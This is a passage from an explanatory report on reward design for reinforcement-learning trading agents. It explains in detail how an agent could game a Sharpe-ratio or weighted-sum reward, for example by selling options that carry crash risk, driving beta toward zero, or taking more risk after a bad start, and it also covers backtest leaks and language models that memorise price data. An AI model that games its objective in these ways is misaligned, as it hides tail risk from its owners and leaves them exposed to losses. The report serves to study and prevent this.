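The logarithm also makes almost no difference for small price moves. The log of a 0.1% gain differs from the gain by only about one part in 2,000. The extra caution comes almost entirely from large losses, so an agent that trains on quiet years will learn little of it. Bertašius tried three profit rewards on the euro-dollar exchange rate without letting the agent borrow. Learning was smoothest with the plain change in account value, and erratic early on with both percentage and log changes. The percentage reward has no built-in caution, so the more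 likely cause of the erratic learning is that both rewards were very small numbers.

### Costs and penalties

The reward should include trading costs at their actual size, as an experiment by Sadighian shows. He trained market-making agents on eight days of Bitcoin data with seven rewards and tested them on 30 later days. He did 24 runs for each reward, varying the learning algorithm, the inputs and how he divided time into steps.

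| Reward | Profitable runs out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Price changes on current holdings | 0 |
| Price changes on current holdings, plus realised profit | 7 |
| Realised profit only | 6 |
| Realised profit, reduced price losses, no price gains, bonus for each filled order | 2 |
| The same without the bonus, and with a cap on realised profit | 6 |
| Fixed reward for reaching a profit target, fixed penalty for hitting a loss limit | 11 |
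| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6 |

The reward in the first row left out trading costs. Its agents traded often, held positions briefly and lost between 0.9% and 56.5%, mostly to those costs. The earlier worked example had the same omission, but these agents traded on real prices. The reward in the second row has a subtler fault. As written, Sadighian's formula counts each gain twice, once as the price rises and again when the agent closes the position, but subtracts the trading fee only once. Costs therefore have half the weight they should relative to gains.

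The table is better evidence about which rewards fail than about which work. Only one of the 168 runs beat holding Bitcoin, by 17.6% to 16.3%.

Agents can also learn to stop trading. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) describes agents that trade electricity for a solar producer. The producer promises a certain output the day before and must settle any shortfall or surplus at a price that can be very high. When the reward was total profit, it included the settlement that would have occurred without any trading. This amount was so much larger than the gains from good trades that the agents learned not to trade. Rewarding profit relative to not trading solved the problem. This subtracts an amount the agent cannot influence, so the best policy stays the same, but the reward now shows the effect of the agent's trades.

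Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, saw something similar in a small simulation. A market maker trained on profit alone repeatedly earned exactly 0, apparently by quoting prices that nobody would accept. A second agent, trained with penalties for low cash and large holdings, earned more profit. Episodes ended if the agent ran out of cash, and Nand and Guney suggest that the penalties steered it away from trades that would leave it short of money later.

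Neither case is reward hacking, because the idle agents did badly on their own reward. In the same market, an agent that maximised expected profit would have an expected profit at least as high as that of an agent with an added penalty. If an agent trained to maximise expected profit falls short of this, training has failed to find the best policy. Developers need to distinguish reward hacking from failed training, because a better objective will not help an agent that cannot learn to maximise its current one.

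In other cases the reward itself makes the agent inactive. The reward in *AlphaQuanter* (2025), a stock-trading system, uses a threshold of 1.5%, and agents trained with a higher threshold held more. Moving the threshold half a percentage point in either direction cut the annual return by about 40%, and badly chosen values made the agent settle on a single action, such as always buying or always holding.

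Penalties on inventory (the shares a market maker has accumulated) have worked better. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that using plain profit as the reward often made training unstable and gave poor results on new data. One of its alternatives shrinks gains from price moves on inventory but counts losses in full, so the agent is rewarded relatively more for earning the spread than for speculating. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared four rewards over 150 trading sessions, and the agent trained on profit alone did much worse than the others on both marked profit and inventory control. But Cheridito and Weiss found that their inventory penalty made profits steadier and lower on average, as theory predicts for an agent that has learned its task well. An inventory penalty may therefore raise profit when the agent learns poorly and lower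 it when the agent learns well.

Adding terms to a reward does not reliably help. Saidd (2026), in *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, built a reward from eleven terms, including penalties for volatility, trading costs, frequent trading and adding to losing positions. He switched the terms on in stages, starting from profit. The Sharpe ratio began at 0.41, fell to 0.24 at the next stage, rose to 0.69, fell back to 0.41 and ended at 0.77 with the full reward. Turnover rose by 9% at first but ended 27% below its starting level.

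Saidd attributes the ups and downs to interactions between the parts. They could also be due to chance, because he trained each version once and measured it on the data it had trained on. Bertašius repeated his training five times, and the Sharpe ratio for a single unchanged reward had a standard deviation of 0.17, about the size of Saidd's first drop. The comparison is rough because the two used different data. Reducing the available actions from ten to three had a bigger effect than any change in Saidd's reward. With three actions, the full reward gave a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, although the total return fell from 57% to 33%.

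Bertašius's own comparison favours plain profit.

| Reward | Sharpe ratio | Gain in account | Largest fall from a peak, as a share of starting account | Trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in account value | 1.14 | 9.3% | 7.6% | 186 |
| Recent profit relative to recent losses (Sortino ratio) | 0.30 | 2.2% | 10.0% | 273 |
| Profit minus penalties for risk, costs and falls from a peak | 0.96 | 6.6% | 4.0% | 959 |

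The agent rewarded with a ratio meant to discourage losses suffered the largest fall. The agent with several penalties in its reward halved the fall but traded five times as often as the profit-only agent, even though one of the penalties was for trading costs. The thesis contradicts itself on whether the simulator charged for trades, so those 959 trades might have been unprofitable at a real broker.

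In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025) argue that rewarding a single measure encourages reward hacking, so they propose a weighted sum of annual return, downside risk, performance against a benchmark and the Treynor ratio. They report good results on a few stocks, but they do not compare the sum with its separate parts, so the results cannot show that combining the measures was responsible.

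The weighted sum used by Srivastava and colleagues also has a loophole in its Treynor ratio, which divides the return above the risk-free rate by beta, a measure of how much a portfolio moves with the market. A portfolio that earns 8% above the risk-free rate with a beta of 1 scores 0.08, while one that earns 1% above it with a beta of 0.05 scores 0.20. Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta stays above about 0.3, but their agent can sell short, and nothing in the trading rules they describe stops it from pushing beta close to zero. An agent can raise any weighted sum through whichever term is easiest to inflate, and this is still true when one term is a penalty from a trained detector of forbidden behaviour.

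### What a reward cannot express

Some aims cannot be expressed by any choice of weights. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, studied which aims a developer can express with a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. They count an aim as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies in the right order. Training in a complicated environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward must also favour the better of two imperfect policies.

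Their first theorem concerns several objectives at once, such as profit and risk. If a single Markov reward can express the combined aim, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards can express it too. This means that the reward can put a price on risk but cannot set a limit. Suppose a firm wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average exposure to 10 million dollars or less. These are invented figures for three policies:

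| Policy | Average exposure (millions) | Profit | Firm's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | 5 | Second |
| Moderate | 8 | 6 | First |
| Bold | 12 | 9 | Third |

With a penalty of w for each million of exposure, the moderate policy beats the cautious one only if 6 − 8w > 5, so w must be below 0.125. It beats the bold one only if 6 − 8w > 9 − 12w, so w must be above 0.75, and no weight meets both conditions. Skalse and Abate show that the same problem arises for rules of strict priority, such as "obey the law first, then maximise profit", except in trivial cases. This is a further reason to exclude illegal policies outright rather than penalise the agent for them.

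A standard way to model caution is to apply a function to the total that flattens out as the total grows, like the logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less. Skalse and Abate's second theorem shows that no Markov reward over the same states can do this to the cumulative reward. If two rewards rank every sequence of states and actions in the same order, and γ is at least 0.5, then one cumulative reward is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A cautious agent's choice may depend on what it has already won or lost. A 1,000-dollar loss matters far more to an account of 2,000 dollars than to one of 100,000, but the reward can reflect this only if the state records the account's size.

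Adding wealth to the state solves this problem. Let W be the agent's wealth before a step, W′ its wealth afterwards, and u the function that describes the owner's attitude to risk. The reward for the step can then be u(W′) − u(W), and without discounting these rewards add up to u(final wealth) − u(starting wealth). The log reward is the case where u is the logarithm. The theorem still holds because it covers every conceivable sequence of states, including ones where the recorded wealth jumps without any profit. Skalse and Abate accept that rewards can express more aims if impossible sequences are left out, but object that the developer would need detailed knowledge of the environment. That objection has little force here, because profit changes wealth by the same amount in every market. Many trading agents, including Wang and Zhang's, already have the necessary information in their state.

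Adding wealth to the state does not make limits or strict priorities expressible. It also doesn't record the path that wealth took, so a developer who wants to penalise falls from a peak has to add the highest value so far. Some measures of risk, such as variance and the Sharpe ratio, depend on the whole spread of outcomes, and no added state can turn them into a sum of rewards. Suppose an owner scores policies by the average of final wealth minus a multiple of its variance, and two policies with different averages get the same score. Choosing between them by coin toss adds variance, so the owner scores the coin toss lower than either policy. But under any reward, a coin toss between two equally good policies is exactly as good as each of them.

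According to Skalse and Abate, rewards also handle aims poorly when they concern what the agent could do rather than what it does. A fund might want its agent always to be able to sell everything within a day, whether or not it ever needs to. A developer could write a reward for this in one market by working out which holdings are easy to sell there. In a different market, the agent could earn the same reward for holdings that nobody wants to buy.

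### The differential Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio has no value for a single step, so a developer who wants to train on it needs a substitute. John Moody and his colleagues developed the best-known one, the differential Sharpe ratio, in the late 1990s. It measures how much the latest return changes a running estimate of the ratio.

The estimate uses two moving averages, A for returns and B for squared returns. After each new return R, the program updates them by a small fraction η:

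new A = A + η(R − A)

new B = B + η(R² − B)

The variance of returns is B − A², so if the risk-free rate is zero, the running Sharpe ratio is

S = A / √(B − A²)

For small η, the change in S is approximately η times its derivative with respect to η. Write ΔA for R − A and ΔB for R² − B. Differentiating S gives

D = ΔA / (B − A²)^(1/2) − ½A(ΔB − 2AΔA) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

and putting both parts over the same denominator gives the usual formula, which Sadighian also used:

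D = (BΔA − ½AΔB) / (B − A²)^(3/2)

D is the reward for the step. It depends on the old values of A and B, so the state must include them for the reward to be Markov, just as it must include wealth for a cautious agent.

The approximation uses a moving Sharpe ratio, which gives recent returns more weight, rather than the Sharpe ratio of the whole record. With η at 0.01, as in Sadighian's experiment, the latest 100 steps carry 63% of the weight in each average. If the approximation were exact, the undiscounted rewards, multiplied by η, would add up to the change in the moving ratio over the episode. The total would then depend mostly on how the episode finished.

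The formula also shares a flaw with the Sharpe ratio. Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) note that the ratio penalises returns above E[R²]/E[R], and they use a quadratic utility instead to reduce the problem. In the differential version, the reward peaks at R = B/A and falls for larger gains. For a strategy that has averaged 1% a month with a standard deviation of 2%, A is 1 and B is 5 in percentage units, so the reward is highest for a monthly gain of 5%. A gain of 8% earns the same reward as a gain of 2%, and a gain of 10% earns the same as no gain.

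In Sadighian's tests, some agents trained on the differential Sharpe ratio learned very stable strategies and others learned nothing, even when he changed the random seed. But he calculated R from price changes on current holdings, so these agents were not charged for trading. Neither were the agents he rewarded directly with those price changes, and they lost money in all 24 runs.

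## How the Sharpe ratio and other performance measures are gamed

Investors have ranked fund managers by the Sharpe ratio since the 1960s, so managers had a reason to game it long before anyone trained a program on it. Economists have worked out which strategies maximise the ratio without any ability to forecast. Training an agent on the ratio pushes it towards those strategies.

### Perfect forecasts with a modest score

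Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, imagined analysts who know which companies in their industry will do best over the coming year, but not how the industry itself will do. Each analyst buys the better half of the industry and sells the worse half short. On American share prices from 1981 to 1999, with each industry weighted equally, the shares they bought would have beaten the shares they sold by 64% a year on average, and by 46% in the worst year. The Sharpe ratio of this impossible record is only 4.26. For utilities alone it is 2.54, which is within the range of 1 to 3 that Goetzmann and colleagues say hypothetical buy-and-hold strategies often score.

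The ratio is so low because the good years differed from each other. The best year returned 101%, and the standard deviation counts such a high return as risk. If the analysts had given away everything above 60% each year, their average return would have fallen to 57%, but their Sharpe ratio would have risen to about 11.7. If they had given away everything above the worst year's 46%, every year's return would have been the same and the ratio would have been infinite. An agent rewarded with the Sharpe ratio can therefore increase its reward by giving away its owner's highest returns, and increase it further by selling them.

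### Selling the best and worst years

Options make such a sale possible. An investor who holds a share index can collect a premium by selling calls, which gives up the index's largest gains, or by selling puts, which takes on other people's largest losses.

Goetzmann and colleagues assumed an interest rate of 5% and an index with an expected return of 15% a year and a volatility of 15%. They also assumed that options trade at the prices given by the Black–Scholes formula, the standard pricing model, so the seller doesn't benefit from mispricing and needs no forecast.

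| Strategy | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| Hold the index | 0.631 |
| Also sell calls at a level 1% above today's | 0.731 |
| Sell calls at 12% above today's level and puts at 12% below | 0.743 |
| Best possible with any set of options on the index | 0.748 |

In the third strategy, the trader sells 0.77 calls and 2.58 puts for each unit of the index. The premiums bring in about 4.7 cents per dollar of index, so the trader has to put up only 95.3 cents. The returns compare as follows.

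| Change in index over the year | Return from holding the index | Return from also selling the options |
|---|---|---|
| −30% | −30% | −75% |
| −20% | −20% | −38% |
| −10% | −10% | −6% |
| 0 | 0 | +5% |
| +10% | +10% | +15% |
| +20% | +20% | +19% |
| +40% | +40% | +24% |

The option seller beats the index in about 57% of years. In this model, the index falls by 20% or more in fewer than one year in a hundred, and in those years the seller loses a large part of the fund.

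This shape is no accident of the two contracts. Goetzmann and colleagues derived the payoff with the highest possible Sharpe ratio. For each possible outcome i, its return above the interest rate is

x_i = x̄ + γ(1 − q_i/p_i)

Here x̄ is the average return above the interest rate, γ is a positive constant and p_i is the probability of outcome i. Leaving interest aside, q_i is the market price of a contract that pays 1 dollar if outcome i happens and nothing otherwise. The ratio q_i/p_i is high for a crash, because people will pay more than the odds justify for money that arrives when they are poor. A trader following the formula sells contracts on outcomes where this ratio is high, and so takes large losses in a crash. In a boom the ratio is low, but it can't fall below zero, so the return can never exceed x̄ + γ, while losses have no such limit. If the strategy earns the same average as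 the index, its best possible year is about 31% above the interest rate.

Related measures have the same weakness. The information ratio, which divides the return above a benchmark by the volatility of that difference, has the same maximum as the Sharpe ratio, and a similar portfolio reaches it. Alpha is the part of a fund's average return that its exposure to a benchmark doesn't explain, and investors often treat it as a sign of skill. In the example above, the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio would have an alpha of about 3 percentage points a year. Borrowing to enlarge the position would raise the alpha further.

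Gaming the Sharpe ratio with fairly priced options raises its true value by less than a fifth, from 0.631 to 0.748. If the manager reports monthly returns, the monthly ratio rises only from 0.192 to 0.194. Guasoni, Huberman and Wang (2011), in *Performance maximization of actively managed funds*, similarly found that with Black–Scholes prices an investor would need thousands of months of data before the false alpha became statistically significant. But they also note that selling call options on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, has produced significant alphas in practice. They explain that sellers can do much better when option prices imply more volatility than the market turns out to have.

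### A record with no crash in it

An investor can only estimate the true Sharpe ratio from a few years of returns. If those years contain no crash, the estimate can be far higher than any of the figures above.

Lo (2001), in *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, made this point with an invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners. He used actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999 to calculate what the fund would have earned by regularly selling put options on the S&P 500. The options lasted up to three months and would cost the fund money only if the index fell by more than about 7%.

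| 1992–1999 | Lo's fund | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Total return | 2,721% | 367% |
| Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |

The warning sign came in August and September 1998, when the fund lost 18.3% and then 16.2%, about twice the fall in the index. But it gained 27% in October and finished the year up 87%, so an investor looking at annual figures would have missed these losses. The index never fell by as much as 9% in a month during those eight years, so the data are little help in predicting how the fund would do in a worse month.

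Investors have made this mistake. Goetzmann and colleagues cite a *Wall Street Journal* account of Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of "the highest Sharpe ratio in the industry" in 1998. The fund apparently relied partly on selling put options. Its manager reportedly said he could guarantee 1% to 2% a month in flat or rising markets, and that the fund could lose money only if the underlying stocks fell by more than 30%. The Art Institute of Chicago, which had invested in the fund, lost nearly $43 million.

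Banning options would not stop an agent from doing this. Lo describes a second invented fund that holds only shares and cash. In one of its stocks, which starts at 40 dollars, the fund buys more as the price falls and sells as the price rises. The trades are calculated to copy the payoff of having sold put options on 10 million shares with a strike price of 25 dollars. They look like ordinary bargain-hunting, so a developer who saw the full list might still not recognise the strategy. The template for trading agents in the opening section includes every action this strategy needs, because it lets an agent buy or sell whole numbers of shares each day.

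### Taking more risk after a bad start

An agent can also raise its Sharpe ratio by changing how much risk it takes partway through. Suppose a training episode lasts ten years and the agent's only reward, given at the end, is the Sharpe ratio of its ten annual returns. After four years, the first four returns are fixed. Borrowing more at that point does not change the Sharpe ratio the agent can expect over the remaining six years, but it gives those years more weight in the ten-year ratio because their gains and losses are larger.

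Goetzmann and colleagues worked out the best amount of risk. Let m be the average return above the interest rate so far, S the Sharpe ratio so far, and S* the best ratio available from now on. If m is positive, the agent should aim for a future average return above the interest rate of

m × (1 + 1/S²) / (1 + 1/S*²)

With a best available ratio of 0.6 and a past volatility of 15%, this gives the following targets.

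| Average so far | Sharpe ratio so far | Target from now on | Volatility this requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.13 | 30% | 51% |
| 6% | 0.40 | 12% | 19% |
| 9% | 0.60 | 9% | 15% |
| 14% | 0.93 | 8% | 13% |

For the first row, S is 2/15, so 1 + 1/S² is 57.25, and 1 + 1/S*² is 3.78. The target is 2% × 57.25 / 3.78, or about 30%. If the agent has earned less than the interest rate, no target is high enough, because the expected ratio keeps rising as the agent borrows more.

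Nearly all the benefit comes from taking more risk after a bad start. If an agent's average return was 2% over the first four years, it could expect a ratio of 0.40 over the full ten years by keeping its volatility at 15%, or 0.45 by raising it to 51%. If its average return was 14%, reducing risk adds almost nothing (0.724 becomes 0.726).

Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes a different trick, in which a manager who gets lucky early moves everything into risk-free investments to protect a high ratio. In this example, earning the interest rate for six years after four years at 14% above it would instead lower the ratio to 0.48, because the average excess return would fall proportionally more than the standard deviation would.

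An agent scored once per episode therefore has a reason to choose its risk based on its own record instead of the market. Under this reward, two agents with the same holdings and the same forecast should take very different risks if one of them had a poor start. The owner of the agent with the poor start then risks larger losses. In a year one standard deviation worse than average, an agent with a volatility of 51% returns about 20 percentage points less than the interest rate, compared with 6 for an agent that kept its volatility at 15%. The targets differ more when the ratio is calculated from monthly returns, at about 39% after the 2% start and 6% after the 14% start. An agent that maximises each step's differential Sharpe ratio follows the same formula, with moving averages in place of the full record.

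It is unclear whether human managers do this. Goetzmann and colleagues cite one study that found mutual funds took more risk after a poor first half of the year, and another that disputed that finding using daily data.

### A measure that resists manipulation

Can any measure avoid these problems? In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), the economists behind the Sharpe ratio results, Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch, show that a manipulation-proof measure exists under certain conditions. Rácz gives its formula:

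Θ = 1/((1 − ρ)Δt) × ln( (1/T) × sum over t of [(1 + r_t)/(1 + f_t)]^(1 − ρ) )

T is the number of periods, Δt is the length of each in years, and r_t and f_t are the fund's return and the risk-free rate in period t. ρ is the investor's risk aversion, which can't equal 1. Maillard (2017), in *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk*, explains that Θ is equivalent to a guaranteed rate of return. It is the steady annual return above the risk-free rate that an investor with risk aversion ρ would find as good as the fund's actual record.

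Suppose a fund gains 1% in each of 59 months and loses 40% in one other, with an interest rate of zero and ρ set to 3. The formula raises one plus each month's return to the power −2. A good month contributes 1.01⁻², or 0.980, and the crash contributes 0.6⁻², or 2.778. The average over the 60 months is 1.01025, and its logarithm is 0.0102. Since Δt is 1/12, the formula multiplies this logarithm by −6, which gives a Θ of about −6.1% a year.

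The same fund has a positive annualised Sharpe ratio of 0.21, because its monthly returns average 0.317% with a standard deviation of 5.3%. The account also finished the five years about 8% up. The measure is negative because an investor this cautious would rather have kept cash than run the risk of that one month.

Now take out the crash, so that the fund gains 1% in all 60 months.

| Record | Sharpe ratio | Θ with ρ = 3 |
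|---|---|---|
| 59 months at +1%, one at −40% | 0.21 | −6.1% a year |
| 60 months at +1% | Undefined, as the standard deviation is zero | +11.9% a year |

The strategy may be the same in both rows. If a crash has a 1-in-60 chance each month, 36% of five-year records will not contain one, and Θ is 11.9% for each of those. No measure calculated from returns can detect a loss that hasn't happened. "Manipulation-proof" means that an uninformed trader can't raise the expected score, averaged over lucky and unlucky records, so it gives no protection to someone looking at a single lucky record.

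Even Θ, the better measure, would have ranked Lo's option-selling fund far ahead of the S&P 500. For well-behaved returns, Maillard finds that Θ is roughly the average return above the interest rate minus ρ/2 times the variance. By that approximation, with ρ at 3 and interest at about 0.4% a month, the fund would score about 33% a year and the index about 10%.

Rácz lists the properties that block manipulation. The score must rise with returns, and it must be concave (flattening out like the logarithm) so that leverage and unnecessary risk do not raise it. It must also be separable over time, meaning that each period adds its own term to the sum and last year's return does not change how this year's is scored. This removes the reason to gamble after a bad start. Finally, it must take the form of a power function, which keeps it consistent with how financial markets price risk.

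The measure is also much easier to use in an MDP than the Sharpe ratio because it is separable over time. With ρ at 3 and no interest, a developer can give the agent a reward of 1 − (1 + r)⁻² at every step. If every episode has the same length and there is no discounting, the cumulative reward ranks records in the same order as Θ. The reward is 0.0197 for a month at +1% and −1.778 for a month at −40%, so one month at −40% cancels 90 months at +1%. Under the log reward, the limit as ρ approaches 1, it would cancel 51.

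The choice of ρ can make the measure open to manipulation again. According to Rácz, a benchmark scores highest for an uninformed investor only if ρ equals the benchmark's expected return above the interest rate divided by its variance, both in logarithmic terms. For the index in the options example, that is 0.10/0.0225, or about 4.4. If the developer uses 3 instead, an agent with no skill can raise its score from about 6.6% to 7.4% by borrowing to hold one and a half times the index. This would suit an owner whose risk aversion really is 3, but not one who picked 3 because others use it. Morningstar, the fund-rating company, uses 3 in its very similar measure.

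When ρ is low, Θ also puts only a small penalty on the kind of risk that option sellers take, that of rare large losses. In Maillard's main case, with ρ at 3 and a monthly volatility of 6%, one unit of negative skewness (a standard measure of how lopsided returns are) raised the penalty for risk by only 3%, or about 0.2 percentage points a year. The penalty for skewness grows quickly with volatility and with ρ, so developers who fear crashes should probably choose a ρ above the usual 2 to 4.

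Suspiciously smooth returns can themselves be a clue. Rácz describes the doubt ratio, which compares a fund's Θ at two levels of risk aversion:

doubt ratio = Θ(2)/(Θ(2) − Θ(3)) + 2

If a record looks almost free of risk, raising ρ barely changes the score, and the doubt ratio becomes very large. In the example, the 60 months without a crash give an infinite ratio, while the record with the crash gives an unremarkable 1.6. An earlier study that Rácz cites found 34 of 1,710 hedge funds suspicious, and other statistical tests also flagged about 80% of those 34. A high doubt ratio is only a reason to look more closely, because a fund with real and very steady skill would have one too.

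### Why performance fees can still be gamed

Hedge funds commonly charge "two and twenty", which is 2% a year of the money they manage plus 20% of any gain above a benchmark. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proves that a manager with no skill can collect a large share of the fees meant for skilled ones.

In their example, a manager named Oz starts with 100 million dollars. He sells 111 contracts that each pay the buyer 1 million dollars if a particular event, which has a 10% chance, happens within the year. He charges the fair price of 100,000 dollars each, which brings the fund to about 111 million, enough to cover every contract, and he puts it all in government debt at 4%. Nine times out of ten he owes nothing and the fund grows by 15.5%. If the event happens, he pays out 111 million and his investors are left with about 4.5 million. If he repeats this every year, he has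 a 59% chance of getting through five years without a payout, and his expected fees over that time are more than 19 million dollars.

The general proof uses the same trick. Suppose a manager starts with w dollars and wants to beat the benchmark by a factor of x, such as 1.03, in one year. The manager sells xw contracts that each pay 1 dollar with probability 1 − 1/x. At a fair price these bring in xw − w dollars, so the fund holds xw dollars, exactly enough to cover the contracts. With probability 1/x, the manager owes nothing and has beaten the benchmark by a factor of x. Otherwise the fund loses everything. A manager who does this every year with x = 1.03 has a probability of 1/1.03¹⁰, or about 74%, of succeeding ten years in a row. The impostor therefore expects to receive at least 74% of what a manager who really could earn an extra 3% every year would receive.

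Investors cannot solve this by waiting. In *The Limits to Compensation in the Financial Sector*, Noe and Young (2012) consider an investor who initially thinks a manager is equally likely to be skilled or faking. If the manager beats the market by 8% every year, the investor needs about 38 years of returns to be 95% sure that the manager is skilled.

Changing how traders are paid does not help much either. Noe and Young consider a trader who runs a 5% annual risk of ruin to beat the market by 5% a year, and who earns a bonus of 20% of the gain. Five annual bonuses come to 5% of the fund. If the bank instead pays one bonus after five years, the trader has a 77% chance of collecting 5.6%, which is more than 5% because the gains have compounded. Foster and Young show that when managers must invest in their own fund, the impostor's expected wealth remains the same fraction of the skilled manager's.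 Managers can also offset that investment with trades elsewhere.

A penalty large enough to keep out risk-neutral impostors also keeps out skilled managers. Suppose managers must deposit a sum δ, which they lose if the fund crashes, and earn a fee φ if they beat the benchmark by 3% a year for ten years, or 34.4% in total. A skilled manager could have invested the deposit privately and earned an extra 0.344δ, and so would take the job only if φ is larger than that. An impostor wins φ with probability 0.744 and loses δ with probability 0.256, so the job is worthwhile if φ exceeds (0.256/0.744)δ, which is also 0.344δ. The published version, *Gaming Performance Fees By Portfolio Managers* (2010), concludes that no payment scheme can separate the two groups using only their past returns, and that reforms such as postponed bonuses also require managers to reveal their positions and strategies.

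Some performance measures still can't be manipulated, as Foster and Young themselves point out. A measure can fall low enough to reflect even the worst record. If the fund loses everything, Θ with ρ at 3 is minus infinity, so faking lowers the average score however good the lucky records look. A fee normally stops at zero, which lets the manager profit from the lucky records while the investors bear the losses from the rest. Even a bonus based on Θ would have this flaw if the manager received it for a positive score and paid nothing for a negative one. In the 60-month example, the option seller would have at least a 36% chance of collecting a bonus on a score of 11.9%, and would lose nothing otherwise.

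Unlike a human manager, a trading agent has no savings to run out of and can't turn the job down, so the developer can make the penalty for a crash as large as necessary. This advantage disappears if the reward leaves out losses beyond an empty account, since the agent then has the same limited liability as Oz. It also disappears if the training prices contain no crash, because the agent then never receives the penalty. A firm that chooses between trading agents by their past returns is in the same position as Oz's investors.

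## Training and testing on past or simulated prices

Oz's investors could look at a fund that had already traded, but a developer usually has to choose between trading agents before any of them has placed an order. The usual method is to train the agents on recorded prices and then compare them in a backtest, which tests a trading strategy on past prices.

The agent's trades do not change recorded prices, so an agent trained on them cannot learn to push up the closing price. But the agent could not necessarily have traded at every recorded price, so the developer has to write rules for which trades were possible. A mistake in those rules can give the agent profits it could not make in a real market.

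### Trades that nobody would have accepted

The simplest rule is the one from the opening section, which fills orders of any size at the last price. Suppose 500 shares are on sale at 3.00 dollars and the price is about to rise to 3.01. A real trader could make 5 dollars by buying them. In the replay, the agent can buy 100,000 shares at 3.00 and make 1,000 dollars.

The last recorded price may also be out of date. Suppose a rarely traded stock last sold for $50 at 3:40 pm, and good news lifts the whole market by 2% ten minutes later. The file still shows $50 at the close, then $51 the next morning. An agent can learn to buy rarely traded stocks whenever the rest of the market has just risen. Hardly anyone would have sold at $50 after the news, even though the agent's trades look like skilful forecasting.

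Saidd's currency simulator reduces this problem by executing each trade after the agent has made its decision. The agent sees prices at the end of one hour, its order fills at the opening price of the next, and the simulator values the account at the end of that second hour. The simulator also charges for the spread, commission, overnight financing and slippage (getting a worse price than expected), and closes positions when the account can no longer support its borrowing. Saidd warns that simpler simulators can produce policies that are "profitable only because the simulator is permissive".

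Results can differ even between reasonable sets of rules. The same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different backtesting programs, a problem that *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) calls *implementation risk*.

### Information from the future

A small timing mistake can increase an agent's reward far more than leaving out a cost. Suppose a stock rises or falls by 1% each day with equal probability, so nobody can forecast it. The developer includes the day's closing price in the state but accidentally fills orders at that morning's opening price. The agent learns to buy on days when the close is above the open. It earns 1% on half the days and nothing on the others, which gives an annual Sharpe ratio of about 16.

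Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, deliberately planted a leak like this in a study of 453 American stocks by letting one strategy see each stock's return for the following day. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 34.7 on prices from 2017 to 2021 and 51.5 on prices from 2022 to 2025, which Gencay had set aside for testing. Testing on new data did not reveal the leak because the strategy could see the next day's returns there too. Gencay advises anyone who sees a two-digit Sharpe ratio to suspect the information the strategy used.

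Most accidental leaks are subtler. Even the choice of stocks can reveal the future. If a developer trains an agent on the prices of today's largest companies since 2005, the training data includes no company that collapsed, so the agent may learn that buying after a crash is safe. Gencay's list has a similar problem, because it contains current companies plus only eight that stopped trading partway through.

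Gencay's main protection is to give the agent no way to request future data. A language model assembles strategies from a fixed list of inputs, none of which contains future data. Telling the model not to use future data would be much weaker, because its strategies could still use future prices if the program made them available.

### Language models that remember the market

Controlling the inputs does not help when the agent's training data already covers the test period. If a language model was trained on text up to 2024, that text probably included reports of how Nvidia's shares did in 2021. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (Li, Wang and Ma, 2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias. The information is in the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, so checking the input data will not find it.

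*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested five published trading agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. It compared their results from April to September 2021 with those from the second half of 2024, because the market gained 13% to 14% in both periods. Total returns were 50% to 72% lower in the later period, and Sharpe ratios were 51% to 62% lower.

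The researchers also tested memory directly by asking GPT-4o and two other models 2,000 questions about past prices and events, such as a stock's closing price on a particular date. Average accuracy ranged from 85% to 93%, depending on the type of question. In another test, the researchers altered the prices, news and indicators that the agents saw, yet between 69% and 82% of predictions stayed the same. This is weaker evidence of memory, because an agent might ignore its inputs for other reasons.

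*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) reports a similar comparison on five large technology stocks and includes simple strategies that cannot remember anything. The table shows how many percentage points each trader gained or lost relative to buying and holding the five stocks.

| Trader | April–September 2021 | July–December 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 | −17.2 |
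| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 | −15.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 | −21.8 |
| Pitinf-Large, designed to know nothing after January 2020 | +6.0 | +7.3 | +1.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 | −2.2 |
| Buying recent losers | −4.6 | −15.4 | −10.8 |
| Random trades | −13.9 | −24.2 | −10.3 |

The three ordinary language models fell by 15 to 22 points. Random trading, which has no memory, also fell by 10 points, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Pitinf-Large is better evidence because it traded in the same two periods and its results hardly changed. However, five stocks and two half-years are very little data.

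Testing a model on later dates changes the market as well as closing the leak. Li, Wang and Ma instead tried to suppress the memory while keeping the dates the same. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and a higher score makes the word more likely. Their method runs the model once with the financial data and once without it, using a prompt designed to bring out what the model remembers about that stock and date. It then combines the scores:

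adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with the data − α × score from memory

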